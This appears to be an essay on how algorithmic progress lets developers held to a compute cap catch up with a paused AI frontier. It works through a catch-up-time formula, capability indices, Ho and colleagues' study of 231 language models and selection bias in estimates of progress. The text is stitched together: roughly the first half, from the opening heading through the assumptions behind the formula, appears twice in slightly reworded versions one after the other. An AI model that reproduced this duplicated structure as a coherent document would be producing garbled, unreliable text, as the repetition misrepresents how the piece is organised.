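# How quickly algorithmic progress lets compute-capped AI developers reach a paused frontier

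## How the size of the gap and the rate of progress set the catch-up time

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. It comes from better training algorithms, better data and better ways of refining a model after its main training. A developer limited to the same amount of computation every year can therefore still build a stronger model each year, so the limit holds back ability only temporarily.

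Suppose the companies with the strongest models stop improving them, by law, by treaty or by choice, while other developers keep working under a compute cap, a fixed limit on training computation. The capability of the best existing models then becomes a paused frontier, and the capped developers gain on it as their methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out a plan of this type, in which states prohibit training runs above a compute threshold and check on one another. It lists continued algorithmic progress among the developments that could defeat the plan, and rates that progress almost impossible to reverse.

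The catch-up time depends heavily on the pause. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so without a pause, a developer with a fixed compute budget and equally good methods would fall further behind every year.

### Training compute and its two stages

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, by the same report's estimate, but outsiders rarely know the figure for a given model. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported. The size of the gap a capped developer starts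 with is therefore uncertain.

Most of that compute has usually gone into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to training a predictor. Post-training then turns the predictor into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well, such as correct solutions to science problems or working code.

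### Three ways to score a model

Catching up has to be measured on some scale, and the natural one for pretraining is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if two continuations were equally likely. OpenAI measures its models on a held-out body of its own code, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the best later models. If those are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2.

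Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on this measure. Unlike a compute cap, such a limit would not loosen as pretraining methods improved, though developers would reach it sooner. But loss does not measure the effects of training done after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes this objection for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and the figures from the post that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates support it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, while o3 scores 149 with a loss of 0.902. Nor can anyone compare one company's loss with another's, because each company uses its own private code as the test text, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist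 Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, measure the finished model, but they become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, according to figures collected by Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Two models that both score 90% on MMLU may still differ greatly in ability.

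Composite indices get round this by combining many benchmarks. The simplest way is to average them, as the testing company Artificial Analysis does in its Intelligence Index. An average with equal weights has the drawback that a point on a nearly exhausted test counts as much as a point on a hard one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI, uses a statistical model instead, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out:

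score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b says how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so two models can share a scale even if they never took the same test. On the paper's own scale the first GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. (The published index uses larger numbers for the same idea.)

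### Why following is faster than leading

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of better methods. The access effect is that a given capability takes less compute each year, so smaller developers can eventually reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of compute yields more capability, which benefits all developers, including those already ahead.

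Catch-up progress is the speed of the access effect for a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods raise the best attainable capability beyond what any model has reached. People call both "algorithmic progress", which causes much of the disagreement over how fast it is.

Catch-up is usually the faster of the two, largely because a follower can learn from the leader's model through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its compute. Distillation requires a stronger model to exist already, however. If no model has ever used more than 10^25 FLOP, the essay points out, distillation lets developers reach the existing level of capability with less compute but doesn't let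 them exceed it at 10^25 FLOP. A follower also knows that the goal is attainable, and often roughly how the leader attained it.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) provides some statistical support for the distinction. In its data, compute at the frontier grew by a factor of close to 5,000, while algorithmic improvements common to all developers contributed a factor of 7.5. Technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier. However, developers differed by up to 61× in the compute they needed for a given capability, and part of that difference was proprietary, so followers may not be able to use every advance they know about.

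Catch-up progress is the relevant speed for a capped developer behind a paused frontier, as long as the developer can learn from the paused models. If their owners withdraw them or restrict access, the speed should drop towards the frontier rate. It should also drop once the developer catches up, since it then has no stronger model to copy.

### From efficiency gains to a number of years

Researchers compare different kinds of improvements by converting them into compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which the old method's training compute would have to grow to match it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how to estimate this gain from published results by comparing the training compute of a smaller model that has the improvement with that of a larger model that lacks it and performs worse. Ideally,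 the two models otherwise differ only in size and amount of data.

If an old method needed 10^25 FLOP to reach some score and a new one needs 2 × 10^24, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. A developer with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the new method has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP, the actual compute multiplied by the gain. Effective compute is always relative to a reference method and a test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that it can also depend on how evaluators prompt the model, which makes it harder to establish than a count of operations.

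The catch-up time follows directly. Let F be the training compute of the frontier model, C the cap, and g the factor by which methods improve each year. A developer who uses the full cap has an effective compute of C after zero years, C × g after one and C × g^t after t. Parity comes when C × g^t = F. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

years to parity = ln(F ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

| Gap (F ÷ C) | 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year | 60× a year |
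|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 100× | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000× | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |

The outer columns, 3× and 60×, are the ends of the range that Barnett quotes from the literature. The lower figure comes from a study of language models from 2012 to 2023, and the higher one from an analysis of more recent models that matched GPT-4 and its successors with less compute. The Epoch AI essay's best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho and colleagues get 20× if they calibrate on the LLaMA 3.1 models alone, and 6× if they use three LLaMA families. For comparison, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. At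 that pace, a 100× gap would last eight and a half years.

Catch-up time grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so misjudging the gap changes the estimate fairly little. If the frontier model used twice as much compute as outsiders believed, parity comes 7.6 months later with algorithmic progress of 3× a year and two months later at 60×. The yearly rate matters more. Raising it from 3× to 60× divides every catch-up time by 3.7, and at 60× a tenfold gap closes in under seven months. Barnett therefore thinks that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as compute.

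Strictly, F ÷ C should be a ratio of effective compute. If the frontier company used ten times the cap and its methods were also five times as efficient as the follower's, the effective gap is 50×, which takes 1.7 years to close at 10× a year rather than one. Given the 61× spread between developers, this correction can easily be larger than any uncertainty in the operation count.

Measuring the gap in capability lets one estimate the catch-up time without knowing the frontier's compute. Ho and colleagues model capability as C_m = k ln(F_m) + b, where F_m is a model's training compute, k is the return on more compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimate k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297. Together these give the 6× yearly gain in compute efficiency (e raised to 0.297 ÷ 0.168). At constant compute, capability grows only through b, by about 0.3 units a year. GPT-4 and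 GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, which is about three and a half years of progress at that rate, or between about two and ten years across the paper's range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. These estimates track the frontier and exclude distilled models, so a developer that can distill from strong models should catch up faster.

### What has to hold for the formula to work

The table treats g as constant, but recent progress does not look constant. The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found an even sharper change in OpenAI's figures, with log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Neither series separates better methods from larger training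 runs, so g may have changed less than the curves suggest.

There are also reasons to expect progress to slow. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that researchers can find each idea only once and have already made some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. If methods improved 10× in the first year of a pause and 3× in each year after, a 100× gap would take 3.1 years to close, compared with two years at a steady 10× per year.

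The formula also assumes that better methods give the same gain to training runs of every size. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, they would shift the whole line sideways without changing its slope. Ho and colleagues openly make this assumption because they lacked the data to test it. If some improvements help larger runs more, a rate measured while the whole field was scaling up will overstate what a developer gains at a fixed size. I think no assumption here matters more, because a compute cap keeps the size of runs fixed.

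## How the size of the gap and the rate of progress set the catch-up time

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to train an AI model of a given ability. It comes from better training algorithms, better data and better ways of refining a model after its main training. A developer limited to the same amount of computation every year can therefore still build a stronger model each year, so the limit only delays gains in ability.

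If the companies with the strongest models stop improving them, whether by law, treaty or choice, the best existing models form a paused frontier, a fixed level of capability. Other developers, working under a fixed limit on training computation (a compute cap), gain on that frontier as their methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out a plan built on such a cap, in which states prohibit training runs above a compute threshold and check on one another. Continued algorithmic progress is one of the developments that could defeat the plan, and Barnett rates it almost impossible to reverse.

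According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the frontier keeps moving at that pace instead of pausing, a developer with a fixed compute budget and equally good methods falls another factor of five behind each year.

### Training compute and its two stages

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, by the same report's estimate, but outsiders rarely know the figure for a particular model. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. The size of the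 gap a capped developer has to close is therefore uncertain.

Most of that compute has usually gone into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to training a predictor. Post-training then turns the predictor into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well, such as correct solutions to science problems or working code.

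### Three ways to score a model

Measuring catch-up requires a scale, and the natural one for pretraining is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if two continuations were equally likely. OpenAI measures its models on a held-out body of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the best later models. If those are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2 or less.

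Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on this measure, and to stay below each limit until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a compute cap, such a limit would not loosen as pretraining methods improved, though developers would reach it sooner. But loss does not reflect what happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes this objection for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that OpenAI concedes it in its essay.

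oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates figures from Anthropic's post showing that models with nearly the same loss can differ considerably in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137, well below o3, which scores 149 with a loss of 0.902. Losses also can't be compared between companies, because each uses its own private code as the test text, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

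Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, measure the finished model, but they stop distinguishing between strong models as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, according to figures that Understanding AI collected. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Two models that both score 90% may therefore differ greatly in ability.

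Composite indices get round this by combining many benchmarks. The simplest way is to average them, as the testing company Artificial Analysis does in its Intelligence Index. With equal weights, though, a point on a nearly exhausted test counts as much as a point on a hard one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI, rests on a statistical model instead, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out:

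score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b gives how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so two models can share a scale even if they never took the same test. On the paper's own scale the first GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. (The published index uses larger numbers for the same idea.)

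### Why following is faster than leading

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) names two simultaneous effects of better methods. The access effect is that a given capability takes less compute each year, so smaller developers eventually reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of compute yields more capability, which benefits every developer, including those already ahead.

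Catch-up progress is the speed of the access effect for a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods raise the best attainable capability beyond what any model has reached. People use "algorithmic progress" for both, which causes much of the disagreement over its speed.

Catch-up is usually the faster of the two, largely because a follower can train its model on the outputs of the leader's model, a method called distillation. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter cites DistilBERT, an early case, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the stronger model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. But distillation requires a stronger model to already exist. If no model has ever used more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets developers reach the existing level with less compute without letting them go beyond that level at 10^25. A follower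 also knows that the goal is attainable, and often knows roughly how the leader attained it.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) provides some statistical support for the distinction. In its data, compute at the frontier grew by a factor of close to 5,000, while algorithmic improvements common to all developers contributed a factor of 7.5. Technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier. But the same data give reason to doubt that followers pick up every advance, because developers differed by up to 61× in the compute they needed for a given capability, and part of that difference was proprietary.

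The catch-up rate applies to a capped developer behind a paused frontier as long as the developer can learn from the paused models. If the models' owners withdraw them or restrict access, the developer's progress should slow towards the frontier rate. It should also slow once the developer catches up, because it will have no stronger model to copy.

### From efficiency gains to a number of years

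Researchers compare different kinds of improvement by converting them into compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which the old method's training compute would have to grow to match the new method's performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how to estimate this gain from published results by finding a smaller model with the improvement that outperforms a larger model without it, and comparing their training compute. Ideally, the two models differ only in size, amount of data and the improvement itself.

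If an old method needed 10^25 FLOP to reach some score and a new one needs 2 × 10^24, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by this gain, so a developer with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the new method has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP. Effective compute is always relative to a reference method and a test. It can even depend on how evaluators prompt the model, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, so it is harder to establish than a count of operations.

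The catch-up time follows directly. Let F be the training compute of the frontier model, C the cap, and g the factor by which methods improve each year. A developer who uses the full cap has an effective compute of C at the start, C × g after one year and C × g^t after t years. Parity comes when C × g^t = F. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

years to parity = ln(F ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

| Gap (F ÷ C) | 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year | 60× a year |
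|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 100× | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000× | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |

The outer columns are the ends of the range that Barnett quotes from the literature. The 3× comes from a study of language models from 2012 to 2023, and the 60× from an analysis of more recent models that matched GPT-4 and its successors with less compute. The 10× is the best guess in the essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The 20× is Ho and colleagues' estimate when they calibrate on the LLaMA 3.1 models alone; with three LLaMA families they get 6×. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. At that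 rate, a 100× gap would take eight and a half years to close.

Catch-up time is proportional to the logarithm of the compute gap, so moderate errors in estimating the gap have a limited effect. If the frontier model used twice as much compute as outsiders believed, capped developers would catch up 7.6 months later if algorithmic progress is 3× a year, and two months later if it is 60×. The rate of progress matters more, since going from 3× to 60× a year divides every catch-up time by 3.7. At 60×, a tenfold gap closes in under seven months. Barnett therefore thinks that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as compute.

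F ÷ C should strictly be a ratio of effective compute. If the frontier company used ten times the cap and its methods were also five times as efficient as the follower's, the effective gap is 50×, which takes 1.7 years to close at 10× a year, rather than one year. Given the 61× spread between developers, this correction can easily be larger than any uncertainty in the operation count.

Measuring the gap in capability gives a catch-up time without needing the frontier's compute. Ho and colleagues model capability as C_m = k ln(F_m) + b, where F_m is a model's training compute, k is the return on more compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimate that k is 0.168 and that b rises by 0.297 a year. These values give the 6× figure (e raised to 0.297 ÷ 0.168), and they mean that capability grows by about 0.3 units a year at constant compute. At that rate, the 1.05 units between GPT-4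 and GPT-5 would take about three and a half years to cover. The paper's range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year gives roughly two to ten years. These estimates exclude distilled models and track the frontier, so a follower that can distill from good teacher models should do better.

### What has to hold for the formula to work

The table treats g as constant, but recent progress appears to have sped up. The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found an even sharper acceleration in OpenAI's figures, where log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Both series combine the effects of better methods and larger training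 runs, so g may have changed less than they suggest.

There are also reasons to expect algorithmic progress to slow. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that researchers can find each idea only once and have already made some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. If methods improved 10× in the first year of a pause and 3× in each year after, a 100× gap would take 3.1 years to close, compared with two years at a steady 10× per year.

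The formula also applies the same gain to training runs of every size. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, better methods therefore shift the whole line sideways without changing its slope. Ho and colleagues acknowledge making this assumption because they lacked the data to test it. If some improvements help larger runs more, a rate measured while the whole field was scaling up will overstate how much a developer gains at a fixed size. This error would do more harm here than in most other uses of these estimates, because a compute cap keeps the size of training runs fixed.

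A cap might slow research, because testing ideas takes compute for trial runs and a pause at the frontier cuts off the supply of new ideas and stronger teacher models. But developers who cannot buy more compute also have a strong reason to look for efficiency gains, and AI systems may do more of that research. In Tadepalli's simulations, which held compute and the number of human researchers fixed, progress entered a self-sustaining acceleration 49% of the time. That figure is probably too high for this case, because the model leaves out the shortage of compute for training and experiments that a cap would create.

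Measuring capability with a single number also obscures differences between abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on an image-based benchmark. A follower could therefore match the paused frontier's overall score and still trail in whatever ability had prompted the pause.

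### Runs, chips and dollars

The formula best fits a cap on the compute used in each training run. Under such a cap, a developer may train any number of models, as long as none takes more than C operations, and each new model can use the latest methods. Regulators would have to decide what counts towards C. The usual accounting leaves out the compute of the larger teacher model that distillation and synthetic data draw on.

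A fixed stock of chips limits the number of operations per month. A longer run therefore yields more operations, but the developer has to keep using the methods it had when the run began. If methods improve by a constant factor g each year, the best length for a run is 1 ÷ ln(g) years, which is about eleven months at 3× a year, five at 10× and three at 60×. Hoarding compute helps less than one might think. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) considers a constant yearly supply of computing resources whose efficiency keeps doubling. At 3× a year, the third year alone provides about 70% of the effective compute from the first three years.

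Algorithmic progress also reduces how many chips a developer needs to train a worrying model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that if algorithmic efficiency improves roughly 3× a year, a model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later.

A fixed dollar budget is looser than either, because hardware gets cheaper. Scher and Thiergart put growth in compute per dollar at about 1.3× a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts it at about 1.5×. Hernandez and Brown observed that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, so the yearly factor in the formula becomes g times 1.3 or 1.5. For a 100× gap and algorithmic progress of 3× a year, this shortens the wait from 4.2 years to between 3.1 and 3.4. At 60× a year, it saves about a month.

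## A study of 231 language models, 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8× a year. At that pace, closing a 100× gap takes 6.6 halvings, or almost four and a half years. The figure of 3× a year in most policy papers comes from this estimate. Ho also led the later paper behind the ECI formula.

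The method comes from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold reduction in training compute there amounts to a halving every 16 months, but Epoch AI found that such estimates can vary about tenfold with the difficulty of the chosen target. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to about a hundred image classifiers and estimated that the compute needed halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

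### The data

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 language models from 226 papers. They could use around 231 that had a known perplexity, publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and training dataset size. Most of the perplexities came from the papers, and the team measured another 25 models itself. The models were tested on three standard datasets: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which share a test set of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of news text. Some papers reported a dozen similar models, so the main analysis used at most three from each paper, which removed about 50 more.

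These models are small by current standards. About 80% of those with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, while the largest recent runs have used at least 10^26 FLOP.

### From a scaling law to a halving time

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. The team started from the best-known one, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla:

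L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of text fragments in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The exponents are small, so the terms shrink slowly. With β at 0.04, doubling the data reduces the third term by less than 3%.

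Ho and colleagues then let both terms shrink with the calendar as well:

L = E + (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y0)) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y0))

Y is the year in which a model came out and Y0 is a reference year. The new coefficients, α_year and β_year, say how fast each term falls per year for a model of constant size with a constant amount of data. In effect, better methods make the model and its dataset behave as if they were larger. Dividing β_year by β gives the yearly growth rate of this "effective data", and dividing α_year by α does the same for effective model size. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

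halving time in years = ln(2) ÷ (α_year ÷ α + β_year ÷ β)

The preprint's coefficients are 0.004 and 0.068 for model size, and 0.036 and 0.040 for data. Dividing the first of each pair by the second gives growth rates of 0.06 and 0.90, which sum to 0.96 a year. That implies a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months differs slightly because it is the median from refitting the formula to 100 random resamples of the data.

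These coefficients don't reliably show how much of the progress came from using data better and how much from using parameters better. Taken literally, they mean that almost all of it came from using data better. But neither time coefficient differs from zero with statistical significance, and resamples that give a high value for one tend to give a low value for the other. Only their combined effect on compute is reasonably stable.

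### Why the two versions give different ranges

The preprint's abstract gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. The version that Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024 gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, around the same central figure of eight. A 90% interval ought to be the narrower one. The explanation is mostly that the two abstracts report different quantities, as a like-for-like comparison shows (medians in months, with 95% intervals):

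| | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula only | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Several formulas pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

The estimate in the preprint's abstract comes from the preferred formula, while the one in the conference abstract comes from pooling. Between the versions, the team also rechecked the data, corrected errors and changed its pooling method. The preprint pooled the ten best-fitting variants, several of which could be near copies of one formula with a different technical setting. The conference version pooled one variant of each formula, so its range reflects more of the disagreement between formulas.

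For a 100× gap, the preprint's interval implies a wait of 2.8 to 7.8 years, and the conference version's implies 1 to 12 years. The team distrusts the fast end. Counting repeated passes over the same training text as additional data cuts the conference version's preferred estimate from 6.1 months to 3.0, though this calculation also drops about 100 models for which the number of passes is unknown.

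In an appendix, Ho and colleagues use a much simpler method, which is closer to what a capped developer actually does. They pick an old model and measure how much compute later models used to reach the same perplexity. In the conference version, the compute needed halved every 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and every 16.6 months for ALiBi. In the preprint, the halving times were 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. Ho and colleagues don't rely on these estimates, because they are based on few models and change with the choice of target. But the method needs no scaling law, and at the conference version's two rates, a capped developer would take longer to close a 100× gap, between six and a half and nine years.

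### How much of the past gain came from scale

The estimated rate, compounded from 2014 to 2023, gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. The team used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to estimate how much each factor contributed to lower perplexity. A factor's apparent contribution depends on the order in which the factors are added, so the technique averages over all possible orders. By this measure, larger models and datasets produced 60 to 95% of the improvement, and better algorithms produced 5 to 40%.

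The range is wide because scale's share depends on which two models one compares. In the preprint's figures, scale accounts for 59% of the improvement from a simple neural network of 2012 to an improved design of 2016. It accounts for 95% of the improvement from an early transformer from 2018 (the design that nearly all language models now use) to GPT-2 a year later.

Algorithms account for a small share of the improvement because compute grew so fast, especially after 2018, not because methods stopped improving. When the team allowed the rate of algorithmic progress to change at a given year, halving times came out slightly shorter after every year it tried, although only a break at 2017 made a pronounced difference. A compute cap removes the larger source of improvement but lets algorithmic progress continue at whatever rate it had, so the small share doesn't show that a capped developer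 catches up slowly.

The 22,000-fold figure needs more caution. Ho and colleagues did not observe a saving of even 10,000× anywhere in their data, and they write that they have no compelling evidence that modern methods would let extremely small models match much larger ones. One reason is that most of the measured gains depend on the scale of training, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The estimate is therefore more reliable for a tenfold gap than for a thousandfold one.

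### When better developers also use more compute, or less

Compute and methods improved together over the period, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods in a given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can bias the result in either direction, because developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are.

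Suppose, for example, that each doubling of effective compute lowers loss by 0.1, that methods improve 2× a year, and that two developers each double their compute every year. Loss then falls by 0.2 a year. The larger developer always has four times the compute of the smaller, which is two doublings. A statistician who sees compute, dates and losses, but not how good each developer's methods are, will work out the value of compute by comparing the two developers within the same year.

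| Larger developer's methods | Loss gap between the two | Apparent effect of one doubling | Yearly fall left for methods | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2× a year |
| Twice as good | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.3× a year |
| Half as good | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 8× a year |

If the larger developer also has better methods, the statistician credits compute with both advantages, attributing 0.15 of each year's fall in loss to the extra compute and only 0.05 to methods. At 0.15 per doubling of compute, the 0.05 from methods is equivalent to a third of a doubling a year, or 1.3×. If the larger developer has worse methods, the statistician underestimates the effect of compute and attributes most of the yearly fall to methods. At 0.05 per doubling, the 0.15 left for methods is equivalent to three doublings a year, or 8×, when the true rate is one doubling.

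Either pattern is plausible. Companies with the largest datasets often have the strongest engineers. But a company with much better methods can lead the market without a huge training run, while a rival with weaker methods has to compensate with scale. Whitfill gives Anthropic and xAI as hypothetical examples. In simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, when true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% if good methods and large datasets had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% if the correlation was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much developers are assumed to differ. The 61-fold spread in efficiency between developers suggests that they can differ a lot, though it comes from later models.

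Whitfill also offers a tentative reason to think the published rate is too high. In controlled experiments, where researchers vary the data but not the method, β is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. The rate of progress is β_year divided by β, so a β that is nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, and Ho and colleagues explain the difference another way. Most of their models, they say, fall in a range of compute where the two exponents are hard to tell apart.

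A ninefold error seems too large. It would put the true halving time at about six years, whereas the direct comparisons with Megatron-LM and ALiBi, which don't use β, gave 12 to 17 months. Those comparisons have their own selection problems, but they are easier to reconcile with a roughly twofold overestimate.

### What the total adds together

Even an unbiased estimate of total algorithmic progress could mislead if its parts behave differently in future. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that "algorithmic progress" covers five different things, only some of which can keep growing exponentially. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, first published the essay as a quick sketch and revised it heavily in February 2026 after criticism.

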